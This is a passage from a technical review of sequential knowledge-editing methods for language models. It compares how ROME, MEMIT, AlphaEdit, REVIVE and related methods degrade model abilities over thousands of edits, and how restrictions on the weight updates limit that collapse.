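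Each task had only 200 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The collapse is far larger than that, but the slow decline before it would be hard to establish from one task. The falling neighbourhood score and the forgotten edits are better evidence of that decline.

Not all methods go through the second phase. Constrained fine-tuning caused a steady decline with no sudden drop, although most edits stopped working soon after they were made. MEND failed almost as soon as the researchers made a second round of edits.

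### Edits that grow

Ma and colleagues added up the weight changes in Llama-2-7b over a run of CounterFact edits and measured how far the total could stretch a vector (its largest singular value):

| Method | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

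Over the second hundred edits, ROME's total nearly quadrupled and MEMIT's grew fortyfold. The totals could at most have doubled if those edits had together been as large as the first hundred, so the later edits must have been much larger or much better aligned with one another.

One possible cause is feedback. Earlier edits may push the model's output far from normal, so the next edit vector has to be larger to produce the right answer. That larger edit disturbs the model further.

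MEMIT has the additional weakness that its changes to lower layers alter the keys of the higher layers it edits, while C still describes the unedited model's keys. ROME's keys stay the same throughout a run. Ma and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but both fit the faster growth under MEMIT.

Weight changes add up quickly even in short runs. Gu and colleagues found that the sum of absolute weight changes in GPT-2 XL under ROME rose from 9,079 after one edit to 63,247 after 15, a sevenfold increase. Fifteen edits of equal size in unrelated directions would have increased the sum about fourfold (the square root of 15), and fifteen identical edits would have increased it fifteenfold. The share of weights that had moved by more than 7.7% of their original value rose from 20% to 73%.

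### One batch or many edits

Gu and colleagues tested sequential and batch editing on the same eight tasks they had used for single KN edits. When they applied ROME to facts from ZsRE one after another, scores fluctuated but fell as the edits accumulated. They then used MEND and MEMIT to write a whole batch of facts in one operation, and larger batches did more damage in most cases. When they ran several batches in sequence, damage tended to increase with both the number of batches and their size.

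Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, compared MEMIT batches of between 1 and 1,000 facts in Llama-2-7b. For the same total number of facts, larger batches did less harm. This fits MEMIT's formula, and larger batches also mean fewer updates to weights that earlier edits have already damaged.

The same difference appears in newer models. In 2026, Kwon and colleagues ran MEMIT on the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, taking facts from CounterFact and estimating C from the usual Wikipedia sample. When they wrote the facts one at a time, the combined score on six benchmarks fell to zero within 100 to 1,000 edits in all three models. In Llama-3.1, the edits themselves stopped working after about 200. When they wrote the facts in one batch instead, the score declined roughly linearly and came close to zero at 5,000 facts in Llama-3.1.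 Their version of MEMIT protects the keys of earlier edits, but this didn't prevent the collapse.

However, their combined score is a harmonic mean, which falls sharply when any one benchmark does. Suppose a model scores 60% on five benchmarks and 1% on the sixth. Its ordinary average is about 50%, but its harmonic mean is 5.5%. A combined score near zero therefore shows that the model has lost at least one ability, but it may have kept the others.

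### 107 ordinary edits and 107 hard ones

Yang and colleagues compared two runs of the same length. The hard run used the 107 statements in HardCF, and the ordinary run used 107 random statements from the rest of CounterFact. These are the results for Llama-2-7b, with all scores except perplexity in per cent:

| Test | Guessing | Unedited | ROME, ordinary | MEMIT, ordinary | ROME, hard | MEMIT, hard |
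| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | – | 37.3 | 37.5 | 99.8 | 1.19 × 10¹¹ | 68,500 |
| PIQA | 50 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 47.5 | 26.1 | 25.5 |
| MMLU (4 subjects) | 25 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 28.3 | 25.4 | 24.7 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 68.1 | 67.3 | 49.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 18.6 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

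Yang and colleagues conclude that both methods preserve the model's capabilities in the ordinary run. This is accurate for ROME, whose largest loss was about 7% of the score on the two question-answering tests, but wrong for MEMIT. The MEMIT model had not collapsed by their standard, but it could hardly answer factual questions. It kept 73% of its above-chance score on PIQA, 28% on MMLU and 6% on Natural Questions.

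The other two methods failed even on ordinary statements. Perplexity reached about 2,200 with constrained fine-tuning and 44,600 with MEND.

ROME did better than MEMIT in this run, whereas Gupta and colleagues found the reverse. The choice of statements probably explains part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues removed every statement known to collapse a model on its own, which eliminated ROME's most common type of failure, while Gupta and colleagues kept such statements. The two studies also used different models, Llama-2-7b and GPT-J.

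In the hard run, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits. MEMIT seemed to do little damage to GPT-2 XL, whose perplexity ended at 73, but only 23 of the 107 edits had worked. Similarly, on the 469 harder statements from GPT-3.5, GPT-2 XL's perplexity stayed below 550 under MEMIT, but only about 1% of the edits succeeded. Low damage is therefore meaningful only alongside the success rate, since a model may stay intact because the edits failed.

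### Which layer to edit

In Llama-2-7b, which has 32 layers, ROME normally edits layer 5. Lin and colleagues moved the edits to other layers and tested the model on CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions. The unedited model scored 49.6%, and after 100 edits at layer 20 it scored 46.3%. Only 20 edits at layer 5, 10 or 15 severely damaged it. MEMIT also did less damage in later layers, and the model lost just 9.6% of its score over a run of edits to layers 25 to 29.

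Lin and colleagues also used a second model, Vicuna-7B, to compute the perplexity of the edited models' written answers. Perplexity usually measures a model's predictions on ordinary text, but here it measures the fluency of the model's output. It was about 7.6 after one edit. After 100 edits, it was 14 at layer 5 and 11 at layer 20, but 9,830 at layer 25 and 1,444 at layer 30.

The two tests rank the layers very differently. After edits at layers 25 and 30, the model kept a high CommonsenseQA score but wrote meaningless sentences. CommonsenseQA counts only the first token here, so a model can pick the right letter and then write nonsense. After edits at layer 5, the model wrote fairly fluent text but scored 19% on CommonsenseQA, about the level of guessing. Only layer 20 did well on both tests.

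This doesn't show that layer 20 is the best place to store a fact. A fair comparison would need the success rate at each layer, including for reworded questions. By layer 20, attention may already have copied much of the model's information about the subject to later tokens, where an edit at the subject's position can't change it. Lin and colleagues found that the edited weights at layers 20, 25 and 30 stayed closer to the originals than those at lower layers, so the edits there may have done less harm because they were smaller.

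### Model size and instruction tuning

Three studies reached three different conclusions about model size:

| Study | Models compared | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* | Six Pythia models, 160 million to 12 billion parameters | With ROME, larger models declined more slowly; with MEMIT, size made no difference |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 and 13 billion parameters | With ROME, the larger model kept more of its coding and multilingual ability, but lost knowledge just as fast |
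| Ma and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8B | Larger models suffered more |

The finding that editing damages larger models more rests on the weakest comparison. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL's task scores were almost unchanged, while those of Llama-2 and Llama-3 had fallen to nearly zero. But GPT-2 XL differs from the Llama models in design and training data as well as size. MEMIT also often fails to write anything into GPT-2 XL, as the hard run showed. And when Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT on two older models, GPT-2 XL lost its abilities sooner than GPT-J, which is four times as large.

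The Pythia comparison is much better, because those models share a design and differ mainly in size. It suggests that larger models are no more fragile than smaller ones, which fits the smaller overlaps between keys that Hu and colleagues plotted for larger models. To explain their mixed result, Lin and colleagues similarly suggest, without testing it, that the edited facts in a larger model lie further from the knowledge needed for code and other languages, but not from other facts. None of the three studies tested models above 13 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest current models.

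Studies disagree less about instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Li and colleagues found that it slowed the decline, most clearly with MEMIT. Lin and colleagues found that under ROME the chat version of Llama-2-7b declined less than the base version on knowledge questions, but not on code or multilingual questions. The protection is limited, since the models whose scores fell to zero within 1,000 edits in Kwon and colleagues' tests were all instruction-tuned.

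### Which abilities fail first

In the 2026 runs, mathematics and code failed first. With 2,000 facts written in one batch, OLMo-2 scored 52.7% on MMLU but 14.0% on HumanEval, which tests the ability to write short working programs. When Kwon and colleagues estimated C on the mixture of texts used to train OLMo-2 instead of the Wikipedia sample, HumanEval rose to 23.8% and MMLU to 55.2%. The editing method and the number of facts were the same, so part of the loss in coding came from estimating C on text that contains little code.

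Kwon and colleagues also cite *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (Chhetri, Siddique and Farooq, 2025), which tested editing on models specialised in code. They say editing reduced the share of syntactically valid programs by up to 86 percentage points.

Damage is also more likely to spoil long answers. If it makes 1% of tokens wrong and any wrong token ruins the answer, a one-token answer is correct 99% of the time, but a 100-token program only 37%. GSM8K scores are also harder to interpret because Kwon and colleagues required the final number in an exact format. They point out that a score near zero could mean that the model has lost the ability to reason or only the ability to follow the format.

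Lin and colleagues' results show that mathematics and code don't always go first. These are some of their scores for Llama-2-7b after edits based on ZsRE, with one fact per edit:

| Test | Unedited | MEND, 10 edits | ROME, 20 edits | MEMIT, 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP (writing programs) | 18.2 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 3.4 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 38.4 | 9.2 | 33.8 | 32.4 |
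| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | 26.8 | 18.7 | 24.1 | 19.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.8 | 46.5 | 34.3 | 25.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 49.6 | 44.8 | 20.6 | 19.7 |

MEND wiped out coding and mathematics but left the multiple-choice scores nearly intact. With ROME and MEMIT, CommonsenseQA fell to chance while coding hardly changed. By 100 edits, the MEND and MEMIT models scored zero or close to it on everything except MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. Which abilities fail first therefore depends on the editing method and probably on the model, so answer length can't be the only cause.

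Li and colleagues conclude instead that editing harms all abilities to about the same extent. Their main evidence comes from Llama-2-7b, an older base model that is poorly suited to this question because it has so little mathematical ability to lose. It solved only 3.4% of the problems in MATH before any edits. Differences between abilities also disappear once a model has collapsed. After Li and colleagues made 10,000 successive edits to several models, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

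They also tested whether edited models could still recognise toxic statements and avoid common falsehoods. These safety scores generally fell as the edits accumulated, in some cases after only a few dozen, but with many methods they were higher again after 100 edits. One of the two tests has only two possible answers, so a broken model can score about 50% by guessing, and the recovery probably doesn't mean the models had become safer.

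### Why the collapse points differ

The disagreement is large even when the method is the same. All these results come from MEMIT runs with one fact per edit:

| Study | Model | Facts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | ZsRE | Two benchmarks at chance after 20 edits, most at zero after 100 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | ZsRE | All four tasks near zero after 100 |
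| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | CounterFact without hard cases | Perplexity of 100 after 107 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7b | ZsRE and CounterFact | Abilities mostly kept for hundreds of edits |
| Kwon and colleagues | OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 | CounterFact | Combined score at zero within 100 to 1,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-J | CounterFact | Collapse near 1,400 |

The choice of facts is one reason. For ROME, CounterFact is the more damaging dataset because it contains the statements that trigger the fault in the code. For MEMIT, the two runs on ZsRE alone ended worse than Yang and colleagues' run on CounterFact, although those studies also differ in other ways. The type of edit matters too. When Ma and colleagues used ROME to change the definitions of concepts in Llama-2-7b, the model's reasoning score fell by nearly three-quarters between the 20th and the 50th edit, while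 factual edits did little damage over the same stretch.

Settings can matter just as much. Kwon and colleagues chose MEMIT's λ from values between 500 and 30,000, where higher values make edits weaker. They also edited layers 3 to 8 in Llama-3.1, 9 to 14 in OLMo-2 and 12 to 17 in Qwen3. Two studies that use MEMIT can therefore make edits of very different strength in different parts of the model.

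Implementations differ too. For example, Kwon and colleagues' version of MEMIT includes a protection for earlier edits that the method as first published lacks. In their figure captions, Li and colleagues describe MEND as preserving the model's abilities, but in their text they list it among the methods that cause significant loss. This discrepancy may reflect a similar difference in implementation, or simply a mistake. Four other groups found that MEND ruined models within a few dozen to about a hundred edits.

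The collapse point also depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues' MEMIT model had survived under a perplexity threshold of 1,000 but had already failed under a threshold based on Natural Questions. Lin and colleagues tested their models after 1, 10, 20 and 100 edits, so they can place a collapse only between two of those points. One run isn't enough to locate the collapse either, because ROME's turning point varied about tenfold between random samples of the same dataset.

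A model may not keep all the edits made to it. In Lin and colleagues' run of 100 MEMIT edits, 87.7% of the edits worked when tested immediately after they were made, but the final model had forgotten nearly all of them. With ROME, the final model still gave 52.3% of the new answers. To a researcher who checks only the latest edit, a method would seem to work almost every time, even in a model that scores zero on most benchmarks.

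## Restricted edits as tests of the cause

Several editing methods restrict the weight change so that it blocks one suspected cause of the damage, and each can serve as a test of that cause. If a model keeps its abilities with the restriction and loses them without it, the suspected cause becomes more likely. This inference fails if the restriction merely weakens the edits, and it is less certain if the restriction also changes something else, as most do.

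Most of these experiments write facts in batches of 100, so a run of 10,000 edits involves only 100 weight updates. They measure edit success, or efficacy, differently on the two usual datasets. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a ruined model can still score about 50%. On ZsRE, efficacy is the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, and a ruined model scores about zero.

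### Large changes and stretched matrices

Gu and colleagues blamed overlarge weight changes for the side effects of editing. Their remedy, RECT, computes the relative size of the change to every weight,

δᵢⱼ = |ΔWᵢⱼ| / |Wᵢⱼ|

and keeps only the changes with the largest δ, setting the rest to zero. This is an odd test of the proposed cause, because it keeps the changes that are largest for their weights. Suppose an edit adds 0.5 to one weight and 0.01 to each of 100 others, all originally of size 1. Keeping only the first change cuts the sum of absolute changes from 1.5 to 0.5, but it cuts the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) only from 0.51 to 0.50. RECT therefore mainly tests whether many small, scattered changes do harm.

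Ma, Wang and colleagues blamed the growing condition number of the edited matrix, and their method, PRUNE, limits how far the edits can stretch a vector. It adds up the edits and finds the singular values of the total, which are its stretching factors in different directions. If a singular value s exceeds the original matrix's largest, σ, PRUNE replaces it with

σ + log_α(s/σ)

where α is a constant. With σ = 10 and α = 2, a value of 80 shrinks to 13. Editing Anchor Compression, from Xu, Ma and colleagues, slows the growth of the matrix by writing each fact only into the dimensions that matter most for it. They report that edited models kept over 70% of their general abilities.

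RECT and PRUNE do badly in long runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tested both over 10,000 edits in batches of 100. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, made 8,000 edits one at a time. These are the efficacy scores on ZsRE, in per cent:

| Method | Llama 3 8B, 10,000 edits | GPT-J, 10,000 edits | Gemma-2-9B, 8,000 edits |
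| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 35.7 | 26.5 | 32.8 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.5 |
| RECT | 0.0 | 23.6 | 11.3 |
| PRUNE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.5 |

RECT clearly beat MEMIT only in GPT-J, and PRUNE did not beat MEMIT in any model. Limiting the largest singular values is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, whatever role the condition number plays in it.

Wang and colleagues recorded scores of zero for RECT and PRUNE on Llama 3 on every measure, even on CounterFact, where a model with arbitrary preferences should score about 50%. The edited models had probably stopped producing valid numbers, so every comparison of probabilities failed.

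### Growing norms

Preventing the edited matrix's norm from growing works better. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit.

Larger matrices write larger vectors into the residual stream. Layer 8's MLP output made up about 1% of the summed size of all the layers' contributions before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. All the layers edited by MEMIT together made up 85%. Later layers divide the stream by its overall size, which shrinks the relative contribution of the unedited layers. Gupta and colleagues propose that this helps the edits succeed by letting the edited layers override the rest of the model, but harms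 abilities that depend on the other layers.

Their method, ENCORE, adds a penalty λₙ‖W′ − W‖² to MEMIT's objective, which changes the update to

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

ENCORE also addresses a second suspected cause, overconfidence. Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 0.49 to correct facts from its training and 0.77 to facts inserted by MEMIT. ENCORE therefore stops searching for a new value vector as soon as the new answer is the most probable in all the contexts used for the search.

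Gupta and colleagues tested the two restrictions separately and together. These are the scores for Llama 3 after 10,000 edits, where generation entropy measures how varied the model's writing is and a low value means repetitive text:

| Method | Edit success | Neighbourhood score | Generation entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 51.3 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 50.3 | 561 |
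| With the norm penalty | 85.7 | 58.5 | 367 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 60.1 | 524 |

The norm penalty preserved most of the edits but left the text repetitive. Early stopping restored varied text but preserved far fewer edits, so at least two things therefore go wrong in this model. Only the two restrictions together preserved its average score on six language tasks throughout the run. In Llama-2-7b, the norm penalty alone preserved the task scores about as well as ENCORE did, and either restriction alone restored varied text.

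Adding λₙI to the covariance changes the direction of the update as well as its size, so the penalty doesn't isolate the effect of size. In the two-neuron example with C₀ = diag(4, 1), a penalty of λₙ = 3 gives diag(7, 4). Relative to the change in the target output, leakage onto the rare key (0, 1) falls from 115% to 83%, while leakage onto the common key (1, 0) rises from 38% to 63%. ENCORE may therefore work partly by protecting rare directions that MEMIT does little to protect.

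### Overlap with stored keys

AlphaEdit goes further than a penalty and forbids any change that affects the keys it protects. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* sets out the method as follows. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys to preserve. A direction x is safe if it is perpendicular to all of them, so that K₀ᵀx = 0. Since

xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx = ‖K₀ᵀx‖²

the safe directions are exactly those for which K₀K₀ᵀ gives zero. This matrix has one row and one column per neuron, however many keys went into it, so a computer can find its eigenvectors once and reuse them.

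Put the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of zero, or numerically close to it, into the columns of U₀. The matrix P = U₀U₀ᵀ then keeps the safe part of any vector and removes the rest. Hence PK₀ = 0, and any weight change of the form ΔP leaves the preserved outputs alone:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

Within this restriction, AlphaEdit looks for the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

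where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term writes the new facts, the second protects the earlier ones, and the third limits the size of the change. With R = V₁ − WK₁, setting the derivative to zero gives

(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP + λΔP = 0

because projecting twice is the same as projecting once. Collecting the terms in ΔP gives the weight change

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹

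After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3, Zhang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 90.6% for AlphaEdit and 0.1% for MEMIT. But AlphaEdit also includes a term for earlier edits and a penalty on the size of the weight change, much like ENCORE's, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the projection contributes. That similarity to ENCORE may explain why Gupta and colleagues gained much less from adding their norm penalty to AlphaEdit than to MEMIT.

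The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately. In the replication, 2,000 CounterFact edits lowered the neighbourhood score of Llama 3 from 89.5% to 69.0% and that of GPT-J from 83.4% to 75.7%. The edits therefore still changed the models' answers about related subjects, even though the method is designed to keep the preserved outputs unchanged. The scores did not fall on ZsRE, whose unrelated questions are less similar to the edits.

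### Dominant directions

REVIVE, from Zhang and colleagues, protects directions in the weight matrix itself instead of directions found in sample text. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple maps,

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

each of which takes the part of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and sends it out along uᵢ. REVIVE treats the maps with the largest σᵢ as the ones that general abilities depend on. It protects the first k of them, where k is the smallest number whose singular values make up a chosen share of the total. It then expresses each edit in the same directions, with coefficients αᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ, and deletes every term that involves a protected input or output direction:

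ΔW_safe = Σ αᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, summed over i > k and j > k

Because REVIVE works on a finished weight change, it can be combined with any of the other methods. These are results for Llama 3 after 10,000 edits, without and with REVIVE:

| Base method | ZsRE efficacy | CounterFact neighbourhood score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 0.1% → 83.5% | 48.1% → 62.2% |
| RECT | 0.0% → 84.2% | 50.6% → 63.1% |
| PRUNE | 0.0% → 56.6% | 48.6% → 54.8% |
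| AlphaEdit | 90.6% → 93.4% | 52.3% → 60.2% |

Models edited with REVIVE also kept 86% of their original performance on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as recognising paraphrases. Without REVIVE, MEMIT and RECT brought GLUE scores close to zero within 3,000 edits. The neighbourhood scores are less impressive, since the unedited model's was 89.7%.

This supports the claim that edits along the dominant directions do harm, but it is less clear that general abilities are concentrated there. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the matrices from only the components that made up the top 5% of the total singular values, the model kept 62.6% of its performance on four GLUE tasks. At least three of those tasks have two possible answers, so guessing could account for much of that score.

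Zhang and colleagues ran a better experiment, using random disturbances with the same total norm. They divided the matrix's singular directions into ten groups and disturbed its response to the input directions in one group at a time. Disturbing the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while disturbing the bottom three had little or no effect. The damage therefore can't depend only on the size of the weight change.

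This experiment doesn't distinguish REVIVE's explanation from AlphaEdit's. When a random change of fixed norm is restricted to one group of input directions, the average disturbance to a key's output depends on how much of the key lies along those directions. The dominant group may be fragile simply because most keys lie along it. But the researchers found similar trends when they restricted the output directions instead. In that case, the average disturbance to a given key's output is the same for every group, so overlap with the keys can't explain the difference. Later layers must therefore depend more on some output directions than on others.

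### Unstable update scale

Some editors control the size of their updates by standardising the quantities they compute them from. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, call this lifelong normalisation. For each fact, the editor combines the input to the edited matrix and the gradient of the loss at its output into one vector z. It then computes

z̃ = (z − m)/s

for each entry, where m and s are that entry's mean and standard deviation over all the edits so far. A batch of n edits with mean z̄ moves the running mean by (n/N)(z̄ − m), where N is the number of edits including the new batch. If the gradients grow tenfold over a run, s grows too, so the standardised values don't grow in proportion.

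Removing this normalisation step from three editors made Llama-3-8B-Instruct collapse immediately. UltraEdit and RLEdit each made 20,000 edits in 200 updates, and MALMEN made 2,000 edits in 20. The result shows that these editors need normalisation, but it is weaker evidence about why other editors fail. An editor designed for standardised inputs may also need different settings for raw ones.

In a second experiment, edits in the later half of a run succeeded more often when the editor had already made the earlier half than when it started from the unedited model. If earlier edits always made later ones harder, the later edits should have succeeded less often. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to better estimates of m and s.

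They also prove that normalised updates have bounded norms and become nearly perpendicular to each other, which would slow the accumulation of damage. The proof assumes that the gradient distribution drifts more and more slowly. That drift depends on the size of the updates, so the proof assumes part of the stability it is meant to explain. The estimated drift did shrink quickly in the models they checked.

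### One drift, several measurements

Norm growth, a rising condition number and rotation of the dominant directions can all come from the same change. Suppose a series of edits turns the matrix diag(2, 1) into diag(2, 10). Its Frobenius norm rises from 2.2 to 10.2, its condition number rises from 2 to 5, and its dominant direction switches from the first neuron to the second, but its output for the key (1, 0) stays the same. All three measurements can therefore signal a problem even when the output for a particular key does not change, and which outputs change depends on the keys.

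The experiments also suggest that these measurements reflect the same drift. REVIVE does not penalize the norm, but it prevented most of its growth. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the Euclidean norm of one matrix rose from 105.5 to 20,947 without REVIVE and to only 163.5 with it. Without REVIVE, the sum of absolute weights grew less than sixfold while the Euclidean norm grew almost 200-fold, so most of the growth must have occurred in a small share of the weights.

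Norm growth can't explain all the damage. AlphaEdit only doubled the norms of Llama 3's edited matrices over 10,000 edits, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests the model's GLUE scores collapsed after 8,000. Overconfidence is also partly separate from norm growth, because early stopping and the norm penalty fixed different problems in the same model. Unstable gradients are one possible reason why updates grow.

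A researcher could separate the effects of an update's size and direction during actual editing by rescaling MEMIT's updates to the same norm as REVIVE's and comparing the damage at equal edit success. Another useful control would be to filter out the same number of randomly chosen directions.

### AlphaEdit in longer runs

The original paper, *AlphaEdit* (2024), tested runs of up to 3,000 edits. Later studies disagree about how long its protection lasts:

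| Study | Model | Facts and schedule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 in a sequence | Several tasks decline after 5,000 to 7,000; MMLU falls from about 0.6 to 0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10,000 in batches of 100 | GLUE scores collapse after 8,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 8,000 one at a time | ZsRE efficacy of 16.2% |
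| Jeong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3,000 in batches of 100 | Average over five benchmarks falls from 62.1 to 25.5 (CounterFact) or 35.3 (ZsRE) |
| Jeong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 3,000 in batches of 100 | The same average falls from 54.8 to 17.5 or 28.8 |

The number of weight updates seems to matter more than the number of facts. ZsRE efficacy was 90.6% after editing 10,000 facts in 100 updates, but only 16.2% after editing 8,000 facts in 8,000 updates.

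The choice of benchmark may explain why Jeong and colleagues found damage so early. Their five benchmarks include mathematics problems and translation, which require a model to write, while the GLUE tasks need only a short label. In the replication, models with 2,000 edits matched the published probability-based scores but wrote incoherent text. The replicators found a possible fault in the code that generates text, but replacing that code seemed to fix the output of only the unedited models. They couldn't rule out another fault, but the low benchmark scores suggest that at least part of the damage is real.

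The replication's edit success figures for GPT-J are hard to believe. Success was 99.8% after 2,000 edits, 48.3% after 5,000 and 97.8% after 10,000, with each figure covering all the facts written up to that point. Even if every one of the last 5,000 edits worked, about 96% of the first 5,000 must have been working after 10,000 edits, compared with only 48% after 5,000. If both figures come from the same run, nearly half of the first 5,000 facts came back without being rewritten. All four models scored between 48% and 49.2% at 5,000 edits, which also points to a measurement problem. The benchmark curves, measured every 1,000 edits, are better evidence of a gradual decline.

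The replicators also tested AlphaEdit on newer models. After 2,000 edits, it reached 99.8% on CounterFact in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% in Gemma-2-2B. They suspect that Gemma's extra normalisation after each MLP block rescales the edit, so the new value no longer has its intended effect. Phi-3 scored 48.9%, but even before editing, the test showed almost no difference between the probabilities of "Paris" and "Berlin" as completions, so the score more likely reflects a faulty test than a failure of AlphaEdit.

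### Abilities outside the preserved text

AlphaEdit can protect only the directions that its sample text uses, and that text usually comes from Wikipedia. Kwon and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only the text. In their method, Moir, the model generates the sample itself, starting each passage from one random token. They then estimate the covariance of the keys from those passages.

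After AlphaEdit's batch procedure wrote 20,000 facts into Qwen3-8B, the model scored 10.9% on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark with the Wikipedia sample and 79.9% with its own text. With sequential edits, the scores were 0.2% and 56.6% within 5,000 edits. Moir also kept models usable through 10,000 sequential MEMIT edits, whereas with Wikipedia text they had collapsed within 1,000. Edit success was as good or better in both cases, so weaker edits can't explain the gain.

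Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss of mathematical ability to the lack of mathematics in Wikipedia, and OLMo-2's loss of coding ability under MEMIT to the lack of code. But in one of their controls, replacing the usual Wikipedia sample with the Wikipedia portion of Dolma, another training collection, raised OLMo-2's HumanEval score from 14.0% to 23.2%, almost as much as the full mixture of training texts did. Adding code therefore can't be the main reason for the full mixture's gain in coding. The explanation fits mathematics better, because Dolma's Wikipedia text produced only about a fifth of the full mixture's gain on GSM8K.

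*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) argues that using the covariance at all is a mistake. The inverse covariance is largest in the directions that ordinary text uses least, so a small change in a question's wording can greatly change how much of the edit takes effect. In the two-neuron example, suppose rewording the question changes the key from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.3). The new key still receives 82% of the edit with the identity matrix, 65% with C = diag(4, 1), and 50% with a projection that allows changes only through the second neuron. Protecting common keys more strongly can therefore make the edit more sensitive to wording.

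This criticism explains why an edit may fail to carry over to other forms of a question, but not why a model gets worse at mathematics or coding. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* also claims that an editor can safely drop the covariance because the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular. Kwon and colleagues' results make this doubtful for general abilities, since changing only the text used to estimate the covariance changed GSM8K scores so much.

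### Restricting layers and outputs

Other methods restrict where an edit goes or how it may change the model's predictions. HiEdit trains one network to choose about half of the candidate layers for each fact and another to compute the weight changes in those layers. After 8,000 single edits from ZsRE, Llama 3 scored 48.4% on unrelated questions with HiEdit and 42.7% with RLEdit, which changes every candidate layer. Edit success was about 82% with both methods.

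Wang and colleagues also had RLEdit edit randomly selected layers. Edit success stayed at about 80%, but the score on unrelated questions fell to between 30% and 34%. Editing fewer layers therefore didn't help unless a network had learned which ones to choose. The score on unrelated questions reflects more than preservation, however. The unedited model scored only 38.6%, so the edits must have improved some answers, perhaps by teaching the model the question format.

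In a run of 20,000 ZsRE edits, the older methods' scores on most of six language tasks fell sharply after the first 5,000. HiEdit's scores on four of the tasks were still close to the unedited model's after 10,000 edits, and Wang and colleagues describe its performance at 20,000 as strong. HiEdit did much worse at writing false facts. After 8,000 CounterFact edits, the model gave the new answer as its top prediction in only 31.7% of cases, and its score on neighbouring facts fell from 21.7% to 10.8%.

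KLOD, from Jeong and colleagues, leaves the weight change unrestricted within one matrix and penalises changes in what the model predicts. Its loss has three parts:

L = max(0, logit(0.85) − logit(p)) + 0.6 D_answer + 1.2 D_prompt

Here p is the probability of the right answer token and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), so the first term stops pushing once p reaches 0.85. D_answer is the KL divergence from the original model over all the other tokens at that position. D_prompt is the KL divergence over all tokens at the earlier positions in the prompt. They removed the parts in turn after writing 3,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

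| Version | Locality | Average over five benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 100 | 62.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| Threshold only | 2.0 | 44.2 |
| Threshold and D_prompt | 9.2 | 60.8 |
| Threshold and D_answer | 41.3 | 60.7 |
| All three parts | 44.8 | 60.8 |

At least 99% of the edits succeeded in every version, so the gains didn't come from failed edits. However, the full method's edits carried over to only 47% of reworded prompts, compared with 56% for ordinary fine-tuning.

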